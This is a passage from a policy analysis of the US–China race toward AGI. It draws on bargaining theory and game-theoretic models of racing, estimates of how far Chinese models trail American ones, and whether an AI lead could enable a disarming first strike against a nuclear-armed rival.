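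The speed of the shift matters too. Suppose B values the next period at 0.9 of this one, war destroys a tenth of the benefits, and B makes the offers, as the declining state does in Powell's model. Count one period's benefits as 1. If A's chance of winning jumps from 50% to 95% in one period, fighting is worth 4.5 to B and waiting is worth at most 2.3. If A's chance rises by five points a period instead, B can get 5.5 from peace and has no reason to attack, because the rise is slow enough for A to accept a small share at first and a larger one later. A much more patient B, one that valued the next period at 0.99 of this one, would still attack, because the periods after A's rise would matter more to it than those before.

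Powell shows that preemptive attacks have the same logic. A state that does not strike gives its rival the chance to strike first, which in effect shifts power toward the rival. If war destroys 30% of what the states are disputing, his formula gives the same results as Fearon's in the two examples above: peace at 0.6 and 0.4, and war at 0.9 and 0.1.

A rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by giving up part of its new strength. In classical European balance-of-power diplomacy, states that gained territory sometimes let others make compensating gains. Sharing chips or AI models would be a modern equivalent, but it would also change who would win the next dispute. Powell considers a similar problem with strategic territory such as the Golan Heights, where one concession may weaken a state so much that it has to make more. He finds that war is certain only if a concession shifts the chance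 of winning by at least d/(1 − d), where d is the share of the benefits that war destroys. If war destroys a tenth of the benefits, the threshold is 11 percentage points. Smaller transfers are safer, so compensation might work better in installments.

### Two models of the race to AGI

In the RAND paper *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) use game theory to model two identical countries that each choose between developing AGI at a baseline pace and accelerating at the expense of safety. They define AGI as a discontinuous change from existing AI, with materially different payoffs. Exactly one country reaches AGI first and receives A. The other adopts the technology later and receives B, which is smaller but still positive.

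If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. Acceleration by either country also lowers both countries' payoffs by c, which represents dangers such as misuse, loss of control over AGI, and conflict between great powers. The table gives one country's payoffs, with an illustrative prize of 10, second prize of 2 and x of 20%.

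| | Both at baseline | Only this country accelerates | Only the rival accelerates | Both accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | (A + B)/2 | (1 − x)A + xB − c | xA + (1 − x)B − c | (A + B)/2 − c |
| Shared cost of 1 | 6 | 7.4 | 2.6 | 5 |
| Shared cost of 3 | 6 | 5.4 | 0.6 | 3 |

When the shared cost is 1, each country does better by accelerating, no matter what its rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both accelerate and get 5 when mutual restraint would have given them 6. When the cost is 3, a country that expects restraint from its rival prefers restraint too, so mutual restraint becomes stable. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate should still accelerate, so racing is also stable.

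The change comes when the shared cost c exceeds (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 2.4 with these numbers. If the winner's prize were 100 instead of 10, c would have to exceed 29. A decisive first-mover advantage therefore makes cooperation harder, even between countries that both see the danger. The model may understate this effect because it assumes the loser always gets something. A country that expected to lose its independence would see a larger gap between winning and losing.

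Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Each round without AGI brings an ordinary return on AI investment, which depends on the pace each country chose. Cooperation is easier if the baseline pace brings good returns, if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, and if the countries can respond to one another, for example by both accelerating permanently once either cheats. Suppose the shared cost is 1, as in the prisoner's dilemma above, and the ordinary returns are the same at either pace. The threat of permanent racing then keeps both countries at baseline if the chance of AGI arriving in any round is below about 42%. Above that, the cheater is too likely to win before its rival can respond.

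This suggests that an agreement is easiest to sustain when AGI seems distant and may weaken as AGI gets closer. But the chance of AGI is fixed in the model, so it doesn't show what would happen if both countries could see that chance rising. They might start to race well before the chance reached the threshold, since each would know that cooperation would end.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) presents a model in which the United States and China can interfere with each other. In the single-round version, mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. The paper then adds "wonder weapons" (destabilizing weapons that follow from an AGI breakthrough), repeated play, and the possibility of preemptive strikes. Each addition strengthens the incentive to compete and makes the situation less stable.

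Wonder weapons and preemptive strikes have the effect Fearon's model would predict. The effect of repetition is more surprising, because repetition usually helps rivals cooperate, as it does in Abraham and colleagues' model. A plausible explanation is that small advantages build up from one round to the next, as they do among Wiseman's firms. Repetition would then give each side more reason to fear losing the current round, as well as more chances to punish cheating.

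In both studies, cooperation can return when the shared dangers are large enough. Root adds to his model existential and systemic risks that accumulate through misuse, misalignment or proliferation, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation. Abraham and colleagues add that each country must know the danger, know that the other knows it, and have a way to verify the other's restraint. Without verification, a country can't tell which of the two stable outcomes it is in.

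An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, is much more pessimistic. It describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know that AGI is unsafe but race because defeat seems worse. The article calls this preemption, though it means deploying an unsafe system first rather than attacking a rival. It argues that the winner alone gets the prize while everyone shares the risk of extinction. This describes the prisoner's dilemma in the table well, but it does not show that states will race however great the danger. Once the shared risk is high enough, racing is only one of two stable outcomes. To race even then, a government would also need to think that losing to its rival was nearly as bad as extinction, which few governments have had reason to consider carefully.

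### Why belief can matter more than fact

The probabilities in these models are leaders' estimates, which can be wrong. Suppose the true odds are 0.6 and 0.4, which leaves room for a peaceful bargain. If each government mistakenly believes that its own first strike has a 90% chance of success, each will demand at least 0.75, and no bargain can satisfy both, even though the weapons have not changed.

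Fearon describes a mistake of this kind before Japan attacked Russia in 1904. Russian leaders refused to compromise because they believed that they would almost certainly win a war and that Japan would not dare to start one. The Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had about a 50% chance of winning if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence about the balance of forces, but it could not correct Russia's mistake without revealing how it planned to win. A state with a powerful AI system could face the same difficulty. If it proved that the system could break into enemy networks, the enemy would learn which weaknesses to repair. A state without such a system could find it even harder to prove that it had none, since a rival would suspect it of hiding one.

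In his chapter of Kreps and colleagues' volume, Karl Mueller argues that the AI race can lead to more war only if leaders acquire a motive to attack and deterrence then fails to stop them. A government that thinks falling behind could threaten its survival may want to halt its rival's progress, even without a breakthrough and whether or not AGI would actually be that powerful. In a July 2025 article, however, Mueller and three colleagues argued that AI probably won't cause the next major war.

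The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks the years before AGI are the most dangerous. In what she calls the "pre-AGI zone," states know that something important is coming but cannot see how close their rivals are. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AI progress may be harder to see than nuclear progress because it lies in data, code and private computing clusters rather than in missiles that others can count. Kreps expects full AGI to be 15 to 30 years away, which would leave a long time for mistakes. She therefore favors moving quickly, with enough openness about computing power and test results for rivals to follow one another's progress.

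Openness would reduce the risk of a mistake like Russia's in 1904, but it would not solve a commitment problem. In Powell's model of preventive war, both states know exactly how strong the other is and how strong it will become. The declining state attacks because it knows it will be relatively weaker later. Better information might make an attack more likely if a state learned that its rival was only months from a decisive lead.

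Powell finds a similar pattern before the Second World War. Britain was uncertain about Hitler's aims for much of the 1930s and made concessions that it hoped would satisfy him. It became more willing to fight as it learned what he wanted. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted land in the east.

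Kreps's preference for speed is also hard to reconcile with Powell's result that fast shifts in power are more dangerous than slow ones. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, worries that a state could feel an overwhelming "imperative to strike first" if it believed that its rival would soon be able to neutralize its nuclear deterrent, even if its information was incomplete. He calls this preemptive war, though strictly it would be preventive. The superpowers had years to develop ideas such as mutually assured destruction and build channels for talking to each other. Brundage expects AI to change the situation within weeks or months, and governments may believe that it has changed even sooner.

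Uncertainty could also discourage an attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that intelligence about a rival's AI progress is unlikely to be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to strike. This argument is persuasive for an attack that risks nuclear retaliation, but less so for a cyberattack or covert sabotage, which a government might try on weak evidence because it would lose little if the attempt failed. Mueller similarly argues that defenses deter poorly when attackers lose little by trying, even if most attacks fail. The danger is that the victim of such an attack responds with a more destructive one.

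### What Washington and Beijing say about being first

American officials have talked about AI as a race for years. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created, said in its 2021 final report that the United States "must win the AI competition," a line quoted in *IAEA Solution (2022)*. In July 2025 the White House titled its AI action plan *Winning the Race*. Abraham and colleagues cite the plan as an example of how important national leadership in AI is to Washington.

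China has also declared that it aims to lead the world in AI by 2030. In March 2025 its government said it would increase support for AI, science and technological innovation. Neither government's language shows that it expects the first AGI to bring a decisive strategic advantage. A country can seek to lead in AI for exports, investment or prestige, and "winning" can mean selling more products.

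Fearon's work on bargaining explains why such statements are poor evidence of belief. A government can gain from sounding more determined than it is, so its rivals learn little from statements that require no sacrifice. They learn more from actions that do, because a less determined government would be less willing to take them. American export controls involve such a sacrifice to some degree. Successive administrations have restricted sales of advanced technology and investment in Chinese firms, which makes American companies lose business. The restrictions suggest that Washington values its lead, but a government would also accept such losses for an ordinary military or economic advantage.

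The action plan also contains some evidence that the government does not expect AI to bring a decisive advantage. As Kreps notes, the plan endorses open-source and open-weight models, which developers release for others to download and run. A government that expected such models to become decisive weapons within a few years would have good reason to keep them secret. This evidence is also weak, because a government might support openness today if it thought current models were far from AGI. A government would give stronger evidence of believing in decisive advantage if it took over the leading laboratories or spent heavily to protect its nuclear forces against a sudden AI breakthrough.

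Rhetoric can be dangerous even when it does not reliably show what the speaker believes, because other governments have to guess which parts are sincere. In July 1914 the German foreign secretary expected "some blustering in St. Petersburg" and discounted Russia's warnings that it would fight, which turned out to be true. Chinese leaders could make the opposite mistake and take American talk of winning for a plan to dominate them, even if the speakers were thinking mainly of voters and investors.

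The evidence about China's strategy is mixed. Mueller raises the possibility that China would be content to let the United States reach AGI first, expecting to make better use of the technology afterward. China would then have reason to spy on American laboratories but little reason to attack them, since an attack would destroy research it hoped to copy. Chinese leaders might also doubt that the U.S. government could control an AGI built by a private company.

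Abraham and colleagues see some evidence for the same division of effort, with the United States more focused on building frontier models and China potentially more focused on spreading their use. They cite press commentary, including an essay by former British prime minister Rishi Sunak, rather than Chinese planning documents. Even if the pattern is real, it may not reflect a preference. A country with limited access to advanced chips might concentrate on using AI because it cannot keep up in building it.

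Whether a government follows by choice or only because it lacks chips affects the stability of an agreement. A government that chooses to follow must believe that it can catch up after its rival reaches AGI, and that the rival will not disarm it in the meantime. In the RAND model, this corresponds to a small gap between the prizes for first and second place, which makes restraint easier. A government forced to follow might believe the opposite, and its fear would grow as the leader approached AGI.

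## How long one state could stay ahead

A government that lets its rival reach AGI first is betting that it can catch up in time. Vaynman and Volpe make a similar assumption about the whole cartel, that no substantial gap will separate the major powers at each AI milestone.

A lead here means the time a follower needs to reach the leader's present capability, even if the leader has advanced further by then. How much a lead matters depends on what the leader can do in that time. Suppose the lead is six months, and a state with AGI would need eighteen months to design, build and deploy a weapon that could defeat its rival. By then the rival would have had AGI for a year and could have spent it on countermeasures. If the leader needed only three months, the rival would face the weapon without having AGI of its own. A lead therefore matters only if it is longer than the time needed to turn it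 into usable power, unless countermeasures take much longer to build than the weapon, in which case a shorter lead could also matter.

The time needed to turn an AI lead into a military advantage varies enormously. A missile defense requires factories and test flights, while an AI model that can break into computer networks is already close to being a weapon.

### Fast and slow takeoffs

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument for a single winner in *Superintelligence* (2014). He used "takeoff" to mean the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level. A fast takeoff would last minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or longer. If the takeoff lasted a week and the nearest competitor was a month behind, the leader would finish before the competitor had started. If it lasted thirty years, several projects would be partway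 through at once and ideas would have time to spread. Bostrom thought a moderate takeoff could produce one winner or several.

Daniel Kokotajlo, later known for his AI forecasts, argued in a 2019 essay that a slower takeoff could also produce a single winner. He accepted for the sake of argument that AI would bring something like the Industrial Revolution, but ten to a hundred times faster. A country with technology thirty years ahead of everyone else's would have been formidable in the industrial era. At the faster pace, the equivalent lead is about four months to three years, which is ordinary for a technology company. The weakest point of the comparison is its assumption that factories and armies speed up as much as ideas do.

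The same lead in months can therefore mean very different gaps in capability. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmark tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a seven-month lead equals about 8 points. If progress became ten times faster and the follower stayed seven months behind, the gap would be about 82 points. That is more than three times the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5, which came out more than two years apart. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes Aschenbrenner's claim that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind", which he wrote with this sort of acceleration in mind.

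### How AI research could speed itself up

A tenfold acceleration would most plausibly come from AI that does AI research. Better AI would do more of the research, which would produce still better AI. But ideas get harder to find, and if that difficulty grows faster than the automated researchers improve, the feedback loop fades.

Researchers at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, describe this balance with a number, r. Each time the total effort ever put into AI software doubles, the software's efficiency doubles r times. Efficiency means how much AI capability a given amount of computing power provides.

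Suppose AI does all the research, so that doubling the efficiency also doubles the effective workforce. The next doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last one, but twice as many researchers are working on it, so it takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long. Each doubling takes 11% less time than the one before if r is 1.2, and 35% more if r is 0.7.

The table applies this to two identical states, one of which starts the loop six months before the other. The first doubling takes three months, and neither state copies the other.

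| Months since the leader started | Leader's advantage in efficiency if r = 1.2 | Leader's advantage if r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.4 times | 3.4 times |
| 12 | 7 times | 2.2 times |
| 18 | 19 times | 1.8 times |
| 24 | 400 times | 1.6 times |

The same six-month lead becomes an overwhelming advantage when r is above 1. When r is below 1, the follower narrows the gap even without stealing anything, because the leader reaches the hard problems first.

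Nobody knows which case is real. In a 2025 paper for Forethought, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden gave r a central estimate of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They guessed that a software explosion had about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into that time.

The main objection is that a shortage of computing power would slow the research. Researchers test ideas by running experiments on chips, and a million automated researchers sharing the same chips would spend most of their time waiting to use them. Those who expect an explosion reply that better researchers would choose experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones. Diminishing returns are a separate problem, because r must eventually fall as software approaches the limits of what a chip can do. But r could stay above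 1 long enough for a leader to get far ahead.

Recent evidence shows AI research being automated quickly without a matching increase in the pace of progress. In September 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the exact share may be inaccurate. The company found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress.

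These two findings are compatible. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the work would get done only about a third faster, but if AI did 90% of it, the work would get done ten times faster. Progress could therefore stay close to its old pace through most of the automation, then accelerate sharply as AI took over the last human tasks. Anthropic's finding is reassuring about 2026, but less so about the period just before AGI.

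Epoch AI's index also shows no sign of a runaway loop. The best score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without reasoning had improved by only 6 points a year, so a single new method can apparently more than double the pace. Whoever finds the next one first may gain a lead that no one would have predicted from earlier trends.

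### How large the gap is now

According to Epoch AI, every model at the top of its index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months.

The U.S. government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got a similar result by a different method. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind. Its evaluators treated models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

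pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ).

The function σ gives 50% when ability equals difficulty and approaches 100% as ability increases. The evaluators estimated ability and difficulty from 35 models and 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek's model scored close to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

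DeepSeek's own published results would put the same model only about two months behind. The difference comes largely from the choice of tests. On a public set of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% and the best American model scored 100%. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite programs in another language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and the best American model scored 78%. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, whereas a developer can choose which results to report and may have tuned its model to well-known tests.

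*How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also compares public with private benchmarks, and it concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may be an artifact, because people who run private tests often use outside hosting companies that may serve degraded versions of Chinese models.

Other analysts think the gap has nearly disappeared. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called it "effectively closed," with Anthropic's best model only 2.7% ahead in March (Business Today, 2026). In October a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst put the gap at 3% on LiveBench, another benchmark, down from 9% in May (*US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*, The Business Times, 2026). These are gaps in scores, and even a small one can take many months to close. Only three of LiveBench's top fifteen models were Chinese. Still,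 some of the narrowing may be real, since the DeepSeek model behind the October figure came out in September, months after CAISI's test.

Many of the shortest estimates come from comparing open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. The two groups roughly match China and the United States at the frontier, but some Chinese models are closed and some American ones are open. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than it. The average delay was four months, or six if the open model had to have the higher estimated score, so a third of the six-month estimate depends on how the analysts treat statistical uncertainty.

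Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measured the gap in hacking alone. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Researchers tested models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on simulated attacks, including a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI warned against applying the results to other abilities. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a separate cyber index. Because the tests differ, this does not show that the gap has widened.

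Averages can also miss sudden jumps. In April 2026 two American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest gains in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen. In July UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the same 32-step network attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 did complete the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. In a test of attacks on the software behind the Chrome browser, the best American models could run code of their choosing in about 20 of 41 cases, and Kimi K3 in none.

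All the estimates in months measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. The follower will need the same time to reach the leader's present position only if it keeps up its pace.

### Why followers stay so close

China has about a sixteenth of America's AI computing power, according to *China's AI runs on American chips*, an explainer from the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours. Researchers it cites estimate that this gap alone should put China about 13 months behind, but the explainer puts the actual lag at roughly six and a half months.

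Much of the difference may come from distillation, in which a developer asks a rival's model millions of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. Anthropic says the Chinese company Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that distillation closes roughly half the gap, which is as much as quadrupling China's chip supply would close. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities taken from American models, though its report also argues for restrictions on Chinese AI.

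Distillation works only while the leader lets others use its models. American companies can try to block the accounts involved, and a company could prevent distillation of its best model completely by keeping that model to itself. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that such defenses, together with chip controls, could widen the gap to as much as nine months. If the Institute for Progress is right, ending distillation would eventually leave China about 13 months behind.

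China also depends on American chips. The United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, largely because export controls deny Chinese factories the most advanced chipmaking machines and fast memory. 80,000 Hours expects about two-thirds of China's AI computing power to come from American chips by the end of 2027. Chinese companies buy some of these chips legally, smuggle others and rent many more in foreign data centers. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, planning to train a model on rented Nvidia chips and take it home. But controls can work. After Malaysia began requiring permits to export AI chips, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

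Vaynman and Volpe took DeepSeek's success as evidence that export controls could not prevent rough parity. Later evidence suggests that China stays close partly because the controls have gaps and American companies sell access to their models. The US government could change both, so the cartel's premise of rough parity depends partly on American policy. A government that wanted a decisive lead would start by closing these routes, and its rival would have reason to see that as a warning.

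Followers have other ways to catch up. They can learn from published research which methods work and skip the leader's failed experiments. Even without a paper, the release of a new kind of model shows that it is possible and encourages others to look for the method. Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Chinese and American companies also do much of their basic training on the same, mostly Western, internet text.

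Employees who change jobs can carry methods with them, but this seems to help China less than a few famous examples suggest. Moonshot's chief executive and Tencent's chief AI scientist both returned from the United States. But of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Qian adds that leading Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of American salaries and have fewer chips for experiments.

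Theft could close the gap fastest. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and a spy who copied them would have the model without repeating the research. The thief would still need chips to run it. A state with a sixteenth of the leader's computing power could run far fewer copies, which would matter a great deal if those copies were doing AI research. A leader that stopped publishing its research and selling access to its models would still be exposed to theft and to employees leaving for a rival.

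### What leaders may keep to themselves

All these measurements use models that outsiders can test. Epoch AI warns that its figures may understate the gap because leading companies do not always release their most capable models, for reasons of safety, commerce or competition. If an American company used a model internally for four months before releasing it, and a Chinese company released a comparable one seven months after the American release, the real lead would be eleven months. Chinese companies could also hold back models, which would shorten the real lead, but most of them release their best models openly, so the measurements probably understate the American lead on balance.

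Even a released model may differ from the version its developer has. UK AISI and CAISI tested the hacking ability of American models with safeguards switched off, while public versions block some requests. A foreign government that could test only the public version might underestimate what the developer, or the developer's government, can do.

Vaynman and Volpe expect companies to keep publicizing breakthroughs because publicity brings customers. In Kreps and colleagues' volume, they cite Anthropic's November 2024 announcement that it had put Claude on a Top Secret system to help an American nuclear agency assess risks. The announcement revealed that the project existed, but little about what the model could do there. They also worry that visible commercial work could help hide military applications.

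The commercial motive to release models may also weaken as AGI approaches. Selling access to its best model earns a company money, but it also uses scarce chips and lets rivals distill the model. If the model can do most of the work of building its successor, the company may gain more by keeping both the model and the chips for itself. Publicly visible progress might then slow while the company's internal progress sped up, and rivals could wrongly conclude that the company had paused when its lead was growing.

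### What would overturn the premise

A lead of four to eight months is short compared with the years that states usually need to develop and deploy a major weapon. For such weapons, current measurements support Vaynman and Volpe's argument. The measurements support it much less where the model is itself the weapon, as in cyberattacks, because the leader could use the model for almost the whole lead.

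Faster progress at the frontier would count against the premise more generally if China's lag in months did not shrink, since each month would then represent a larger difference in capability. So would a report from a leading laboratory that AI now ran nearly all its research and that its pace had doubled and kept doubling. A lasting gap of more than a year would also count against the premise, particularly if it appeared after the United States had closed off distillation and chip rentals. So would a long delay between building models and releasing them, though this would be the hardest to detect because only insiders or inspectors could measure it.

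Even with accurate measurements, governments would not know how large a lead is safe. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead China, and that democracies should therefore make their lead as large as possible. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, none had a clear answer. Beijing could not tell from a larger American lead whether Washington wanted it in order to slow down safely or in order to win.

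## Whether a leader could eliminate a nuclear-armed rival

The value of a lead in AI depends on what the leader could do to a rival with nuclear weapons. In February 2025, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND published a list of five national-security problems that AGI might pose. The first was "a significant first-mover advantage via the sudden emergence of decisive wonder weapons". Mitre (2025) presented the list to the U.S. Senate a month later, in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*. He asked what the government would do if a company announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1% of human programmers. Such a model could upset the balance between cyberattack and defense, but it would not by itself stop a rival's nuclear missiles.

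To eliminate a nuclear-armed rival, a state leading in AGI would have to prevent retaliation. *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (Winter-Levy and Lalwani, 2025) describes three ways to do this: destroy the rival's weapons before it can launch them, disable the networks that carry the launch order, or shoot the missiles down. The leading state might also leave the weapons alone and try to dominate its rival through wealth, conventional arms or propaganda.

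### What a disarming strike would have to hit

Nuclear strategists call an attack that destroys a rival's entire arsenal a "splendid first strike". Against a large nuclear power, the attack would have to destroy silos, bombers, mobile launchers and submarines at almost the same time.

Silos don't move, and other states know where they are, but destroying one takes almost a direct hit, and silo missiles are the quickest to launch. Many nuclear states plan to launch on warning, which means firing when their sensors detect an attack instead of waiting for the first explosion. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. Pimpale (2026) points out in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a missile fired from a submarine on a low path could cover 2,000 kilometers in 10 minutes, which would leave far less time to decide.

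Bombers are easy to destroy on the ground. In 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and used them against strategic bombers on their airfields, although Russia had long insisted that an attack on such forces could bring a nuclear response. In Foreign Affairs' *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence*, an analyst marvels that a $500 drone could destroy a bomber worth tens of millions of dollars. But a state that fears a surprise attack can hide its bombers or keep some of them in the air.

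Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks, which can shelter under bridges or in tunnels and move at night or under cloud. Winter-Levy and Lalwani explained to 80,000 Hours how AI might help find them. It could search satellite images and intercepted signals, of which the United States probably already collects more than its analysts can go through. China parades its launchers through Beijing, so there are plenty of pictures for training a model to recognize them. An attacker doesn't need a launcher's exact position, because it can bombard the whole area where the launcher might be. Such a strike now needs too many warheads, but it could become possible if AI shrank those areas enough.

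Submarines are the hardest target. Seawater blocks radar, so navies rely mainly on sound to find them, but modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other underwater. AI might combine faint clues from sonar, magnetic sensors that detect steel hulls, and satellite radar that may pick up a wake. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing a single one could ruin the strike. Britain keeps its whole arsenal at sea, and the United States keeps a much larger share there than Russia or China does. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan, an American general, warns that AI that could reliably locate these submarines could erode a state's confidence that it can retaliate.

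### Why 99% is not enough

Suppose a rival has 200 mobile launchers and the attacker has the same chance, p, of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all of them is p²⁰⁰.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survive |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 0.004% |
| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 99.99% | 0.02 | 98% |

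An attacker that could destroy any given launcher 99% of the time would still miss at least one about seven times in eight. Even 99.9% might not be enough, because in the earlier model of cheating with severe retaliation, a state needed to be 88% sure of success. Here that would require destroying each launcher about 99.94% of the time. The table leaves out the submarines, silos and bombers.

The attacker's chance of complete success depends heavily on the assumption that launchers survive independently of one another. Suppose the attacker relies on one detection method, which has a 99% chance of revealing every launcher and a 1% chance of revealing none. Two launchers survive on average, as before, but the attacker now has a 99% chance of complete success and a 1% chance of facing all 200. An attack on command systems would also be all-or-nothing, because blocking a single order could stop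 many launchers from firing. A rival can restore some independence by letting crews fire without orders, but this raises the risk that one of them fires by mistake.

### Why an attacker could not be sure

James Fearon argues in his chapter of Kreps and colleagues' volume that AGI is unlikely to give any government high confidence in a disarming strike. He objects to debates in which people answer every proposed defense by imagining a new power that defeats it. If AGI can do anything physics allows, no state can protect itself and there is little left to discuss. He therefore asks what even a superintelligent system could not do.

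One of his examples is a general who chooses a route of attack by tossing a coin in private. No amount of intelligence can reveal the choice before the order goes out, because the information needed to predict the toss is unavailable. A second limit is complexity. In a disarming strike, thousands of sensors, missiles, programs and people would have to work as intended within minutes, in a combination nobody had tried before. A national air traffic system is also complex, but its operators can test it and correct what goes wrong.

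To be 95% confident that a method works at least 99.9% of the time, the attacker would need about 3,000 realistic trials without a failure. It can practice against its own trucks and submarines, but not against the rival's decoys or its crews when they expect an attack. AGI might produce better simulations, but Fearon argues that it would be very hard to tell whether their predictions were more accurate or badly misleading.

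The defender can also make the attacker's task harder. It can build decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, and encrypt its messages with printed tables of random codes. It could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, beyond the reach of foreign navies. If it became desperate, it could hide weapons on the seabed, in remote orbits or inside the attacker's own territory. Russia has already moved in this direction with its work on Poseidon, an uncrewed, nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel long distances, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defense.

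Edward Geist, a RAND researcher whose work Fearon draws on, makes a stronger claim about sensor fusion, the task of combining reports from many sensors into one picture of what is where. He argues that sensor fusion for a splendid first strike may be too hard for any computer, even a quantum one. The number of ways to match sightings to launchers grows very quickly, from about 3.6 million for ten of each to about 2.4 billion billion for twenty of each. Good programs can often find an approximate answer quickly without checking every possibility, but an answer that misplaces one launcher in a hundred is of little use for such a strike. Computing power also can't recover information that the sensors never collected.

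Geist thinks AI may also help the side that is hiding. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* reports his view that AI could become a "fog of war machine" because it can make military deception more effective. Winter-Levy, who also doubts that a disarming strike would work, told 80,000 Hours that he might not go as far as calling the problem unsolvable. Fearon's argument works even if the problem is only very hard.

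Fearon's argument depends on the rival having time to respond. Decoys are fairly quick to build, but new submarines and torpedoes take years. Fearon acknowledges that a state's politics and organizations would affect how quickly and effectively it responds. His case is therefore stronger when the rival sees the danger coming than when a breakthrough surprises it.

### Whether nuclear forces are already easier to find

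Even before today's AI, *The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) argued that nuclear forces were losing their protection. "Counterforce" means attacking an enemy's weapons instead of its cities. States have traditionally protected their weapons by hardening them, as with silos, or by hiding them. According to Lieber, more accurate weapons have made hardening less effective, and a revolution in remote sensing has made hiding less effective. Lieber and Press conclude that deterrence is neither automatic nor permanent, and they want the United States to improve its ability to destroy other states' arsenals.

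Snyder and Pelopidas (2019), in *New Era or New Error?*, object that Lieber and Press give no technically valid reason to think that American missile submarines are becoming vulnerable. This is a serious gap, because a first strike on the United States that missed the submarines would fail even if it destroyed every silo.

The Cold War offers some support to both sides. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the U.S. Navy was better at tracking Soviet submarines than people commonly acknowledge. Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones. Geography also favored the United States, whose submarines go straight into the Atlantic and Pacific, while Soviet submarines had to pass through narrow waters, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to reach the open ocean. The Soviet Union was also somewhat slow to respond. A nuclear power can therefore leave its best weapons exposed for years,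 but Winter-Levy says the American advantage never came close to making a splendid first strike possible.

Detection has improved since then, but submarines have become quieter and merchant shipping has made the oceans noisier. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable retaliatory weapons for at least 20 more years. That forecast depends on AI not greatly speeding up weapons research.

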